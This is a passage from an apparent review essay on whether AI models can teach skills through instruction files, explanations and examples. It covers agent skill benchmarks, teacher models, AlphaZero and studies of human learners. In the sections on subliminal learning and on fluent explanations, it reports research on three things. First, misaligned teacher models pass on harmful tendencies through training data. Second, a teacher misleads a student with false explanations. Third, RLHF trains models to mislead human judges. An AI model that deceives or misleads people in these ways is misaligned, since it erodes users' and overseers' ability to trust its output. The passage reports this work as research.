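To find out what was lost, the researchers asked each model to write ten files on the same topic without seeing the expert's. They split the expert's file into items, such as a step, a command or a warning, and counted how many of the ten files contained each one. After thirty rewrites, 84.2% of the items that appeared in all ten files remained, compared with 23.1% of the items that appeared in none. Restoring the lost items that the model never wrote on its own recovered most of the drop in pass rate on SkillsBench, about twice as much as restoring the other lost items.

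An instruction helps only if the reader would otherwise have done something else. A model that writes from memory for a copy of itself mostly writes down what the copy would have done anyway. When a model edits an expert's file, it tends to keep the familiar sentences and drop the ones its reader needs. Guo and colleagues got a better result by leaving the expert's text unchanged, marking the unfamiliar items, and asking the agent to include them in its plan. This raised the pass rate by 4.8 points over the original file.

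### Files corrected by trial

Attempting a task can teach a model things that it can't learn by reflecting on what it knows. In *EvoHarnessBench* (2026), agents scored 16.9% without files, 11.5% with files that a model wrote in one go, and 12.8% with files that it revised using only its own feedback on single attempts. They scored 20.0% with files based on records of attempts, and 22.1% with files revised using a teacher's feedback on batches of attempts.

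*From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied files that models wrote from past attempts at tasks in five areas, including spreadsheets, web search and household tasks in a simulated home. A model first attempted half of the tasks. A second model, or the same one, read each attempt and its outcome, noted what had worked or failed, and merged the notes into one file. The first model then used the file on the other half.

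The file improved performance in 75% of the 150 combinations of writer, reader and area, and made it worse in most of the rest. Almost half of the files for household tasks made performance worse.

The model that did best on a task did not always write the most helpful file. GPT-5.4 solved 37.2% of the spreadsheet tasks without a file, more than any other model. A file it wrote from its own attempts raised its score by 4.3 points. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite could solve only 25% of the tasks itself, but the file it wrote from the same attempts raised GPT-5.4's score by 14.7 points. So GPT-5.4's attempts could be turned into a more helpful file than the one GPT-5.4 wrote.

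Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillEvolver*, took the judgement of a file away from its writer. Their method has four steps:

1. Four agents attempt a training version of the task, each with a different strategy.
2. The writer compares the attempts that passed with those that failed, and drafts a file. It leaves out whatever a model would probably know already.
3. New agents, which have seen none of this, attempt the task with the file. Their failures expose instructions that are missing or misleading, and show whether anyone opens the file at all.
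4. The writer corrects the file, and an independent reviewer checks that it doesn't simply contain the answers to the training version.

In *Skill∞*, Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a similar loop but also let the model rewrite the instructions for improving files. In *MUSE-Autoskill*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) built an agent that writes files as it works, tests them and repairs those that fail.

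| Study and model | No file | Model's file, revised after trials | File by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 | 29.9% | 56.8% | 43.6% |
| Lin and colleagues, GPT-5.5 | 47.0% | 53.4% | 59.7% |
| Tao and colleagues, GPT-6 Luna | 45.5% | 60.7% | 56.4% |

All three studies used tasks from SkillsBench. In Tao and colleagues' experiment, files that the model wrote without trials scored 42.9%, again worse than no file.

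As the table shows, the human files were better than the agent's over all the tasks. Lin and colleagues also report that the agent's files did better, by 85.2% to 81.2%, on just the tasks for which the agent had managed to produce a file. The agent's files also worked for Hermes, a different agent that ran on GPT-5.5 too. Hermes scored 51.9% with them and 48.0% with human files.

### Why trial is not always enough

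Some of the information in the revised files didn't come from the model's own skill. In Tao and colleagues' method, the writer could read the tests and reference solutions for the training tasks, but not for the final ones. In one task, an agent had to export the parts of a 3D scene. The agent exported the 60 separate parts correctly, but a file that combined several of them was wrong. The writer looked at the program that generated the correct answers, found the rule for which part belongs to which group, and added it to the instructions. With the revised instructions, agents passed all five final trials.

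That file also contained a program that does the export. An agent that runs the program completes the task, but it may not have learned how to do it from the prose. Pass rates measure the effect of the prose and the program together, so they can't show how much the prose contributed.

The human files were also still better in some fields, leading by 10 points in natural science and 17 in cybersecurity. The revised files led by 52 points in mathematics, but that category had only five tasks.

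Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) got more discouraging results in *Skill Generation Pipelines for LLM Agents*. They compared five methods by which a model turns program code or long documents into instruction files, and gave the files from every method to one fairly weak model, MiniMax-2.5. Its average score was lower with files from four of the methods than with no file. These four included EvoSkill, which revises its files after failed attempts. On tasks about code, for example, the average fell from 13.8% to between 10.8% and 12.5%.

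Usable files did exist for these tasks, because the researchers who built the benchmark wrote a reference file for each one and improved it until an agent could pass, or else changed the task. But they improved these files using the test cases, which the five methods never saw. A writer learns much less from an attempt if it can't reliably tell whether the attempt succeeded, which may be why EvoSkill did no better than methods that ran no trials.

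Whether a file helps also depends on the model reading it. In *EvoHarnessBench*, versions of Codex based on GPT-5 never opened the files they were offered, while Codex with GPT-5.5 opened 82% of those written for its tasks. *Think with Skills* (2026) trained a mid-sized Qwen model to turn an expert's file into a step-by-step plan before acting, and its success on SkillsBench rose from 35.0% to 62.0%. Training on the tasks may also have made the model better at them, but a gain this large suggests that one model's failure to benefit from a file is weak evidence that the file is bad.

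### Models as teachers

In many of these experiments, the same model wrote and read the account, whereas a teacher usually knows more than the student. *Learning by Doing* (2026) compiled files from successful attempts by Claude Opus 5.5 and gave them to weaker models. On a set of banking tasks that Opus passed 57.2% of the time, Claude Haiku 5.5 improved from 19.1% to 28.9%, and GPT-6 Luna, at its lowest reasoning effort setting, improved from 13.1% to 21.6%. The files closed about a quarter of the gap with Opus for Haiku and about a fifth for Luna.

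Swarnadeep Saha, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal ran an early study of such teaching in *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?* (2023). The teacher could explain only some of the questions to the student, so it had to predict which ones the student would get wrong alone but right with help. Explanations improved the student's answers, and a small number of them helped more when the teacher chose the questions this way. Much of the improvement was on the questions being explained, but students that had read explained examples also did better on new questions without explanations, which is closer to learning a skill.

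The same study found that a teacher could lower a student's accuracy to chance with misleading explanations. The models in that study are very old, but the solvers with the wrong mass made the same kind of mistake in 2026.

Edoardo Cetin, Tianyu Zhao and Yujin Tang trained a model specifically to teach, in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025). Their teacher gets a problem together with its correct answer, and only has to explain how to get from one to the other. Its reward depends on a student model:

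- The reward rises with the probability that the student gives to the correct answer after reading the explanation.
- It falls if the explanation contains steps that the student would have found very unlikely from the problem alone.

Without the second condition, the teacher could write "the answer is 17", which would make 17 very probable even though the student could not have reached it by itself. The reward is therefore higher for explanations made of steps the student can almost take unaided.

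The researchers then fine-tuned student models on the explanations. Students trained on explanations from a teacher with 7 billion weights did better than students trained on reasoning texts from far larger models such as DeepSeek-R1, even when the students were several times the teacher's size. R1 had written its texts while solving problems, and its training had not rewarded it for making them easy to follow.

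These students learned through training that adjusted their weights to imitate thousands of explanations, which is not how a person learns from a textbook. The result therefore doesn't show that a student could have read one explanation and then applied the method.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Fine-tuning can even pass on something that the training text never mentions. In *Subliminal Learning*, Alex Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and then had it write sequences of numbers. They removed every sequence that broke the required format, leaving only numbers, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the model chose the owl 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

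The effect also occurred with other animals and with trees, and when the teacher wrote code or reasoning about maths problems. A misaligned teacher could pass on its harmful tendencies through numbers, even after the researchers removed those with bad associations, such as 666.

A preference passed from one model to another only when both had started from the same or nearly the same weights. Numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano gave its preference to other copies of GPT-4.1 nano, but not to a Qwen model. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share their starting weights, could influence each other.

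Cloud and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. The instruction or training that makes a teacher prefer owls slightly changes how it computes everything, including the next number in a sequence. A student with the same starting weights can reproduce those numbers most easily by changing in the same direction, which also gives it the preference for owls. Cloud and colleagues proved a version of this for a single small training step. If a student has different starting weights, training on the same numbers moves them in an unrelated direction.

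No reader can extract the preference from the numbers, so they are not a coded description of it. When the researchers put the sequences into a model's prompt instead of training on them, the model did not acquire or recognise the preference. This experiment transferred a tendency rather than a procedure such as the table lookup, but it shows that successful transfer does not prove that the text explains anything. Someone who fine-tunes a student on a teacher's explanations can't assume that the student learned from what the explanations mean, especially if the two started as the same model. Using an unrelated student, or one that only reads the text, avoids this problem.

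### Grandmasters and AlphaZero

People can sometimes learn from a network's examples, even though they can't copy its weights. The best-known case is the chess study that Hewitt and colleagues cited, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap Through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut et al., 2025). AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess only by playing against itself, and it plays better than any person. It doesn't produce language, so it couldn't explain its moves.

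The researchers looked for directions in AlphaZero's activations that separated its preferred continuations from worse ones. Each direction was a candidate concept, and had to pass two tests:

- *Can another network learn it?* They chose positions in which the concept was strongly active and trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on them. They kept the concept if this version then chose the stronger program's moves more often in new positions of the same kind.
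- *Is it new to people?* They kept concepts that fitted the patterns in AlphaZero's games better than those in games between people.

Four leading grandmasters first solved puzzles based on the remaining concepts, then studied the moves AlphaZero would have played in them, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often in the last stage than in the first.

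The improvement is weak evidence by itself, because the study had only four players and no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's moves. Some of the improvement may have come from getting used to this type of puzzle. The study also didn't compare examples with a written explanation, so it doesn't show that words would have failed. It does suggest a way to teach a machine's concept before anyone has named it. A few well-chosen positions can be enough for a grandmaster, who already knows so much about chess, but a beginner would probably learn nothing from them.

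### Fluent explanations and human learners

People can learn school subjects from a language model's text. In *ChatGPT-Generated Help Produces Learning Gains Equivalent to Human Tutor-Authored Help on Mathematics Skills*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) found that learners gained about as much from ChatGPT's hints as from human tutors' hints. But the model can pass on the many explanations people have already given of this material, as Claude did when it described carrying the 1.

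Help may improve performance without teaching anything. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, a tutoring version, or only their usual materials. Students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than those with only the usual materials, but 17% worse on an exam taken without any help.

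Many students had just asked the chatbot for answers, which were correct only about half the time. The tutoring version gave hints instead, and teachers had supplied it with solutions and common mistakes. Its students did 127% better in practice and about as well as the others in the exam. The tutor avoided the harm, but its students showed no measurable gain once they had to work without it. A test of whether people have learned a skill from a text therefore has to take the text away before measuring the skill.

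Learners have trouble noticing a wrong explanation because they lack the knowledge to check it. Chenglei Si and colleagues studied a related problem in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness — Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (2023). People who checked factual claims using a model's explanations were faster than those who read Wikipedia passages and about as accurate overall. But they tended to believe the model's explanation even when it was wrong.

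Training can make this worse. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models to produce answers that people approve of. People then accepted the models' wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and 18 on programming problems, although the models had not become better at the tasks. The participants in both studies were judging answers under limited time, not learning a subject, so these figures are only indirect evidence about students. Rewarding a teacher for what its student can do afterwards, as Cetin and colleagues do, would do less to reward a model for sounding convincing, as long as the correct answers are known.

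### A complete proof that few people could learn from

Even a correct and complete text may teach very little. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

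At 50 lines to a page, the proof would fill 340,000 pages. Someone who read one line per second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to finish it. They could then know that every line follows from earlier ones without understanding why the proof uses those particular steps.

A version with 76,000 lines appeared on November 25, and Michael Rubinstein's checks, described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed that one too. It is more than 200 times shorter but would still fill about 1,500 pages. The computer accepts both versions, but this doesn't show which is easier to understand. Human mathematicians usually skip steps that a colleague can fill in, which Lean doesn't allow, and spend the space on the main idea and on why simpler approaches fail.

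A proof is also a product of mathematical skill, not a description of it. The Lean file contains the steps that worked, but not the failed attempts or the reasons for trying one lemma before another. Alpöge may not be able to supply all of those reasons either. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Claude could write an explanation of the proof for mathematicians, and they could check it against the Lean version. Testing whether the explanation had taught them anything would then require seeing whether they could prove related results that they couldn't prove before.
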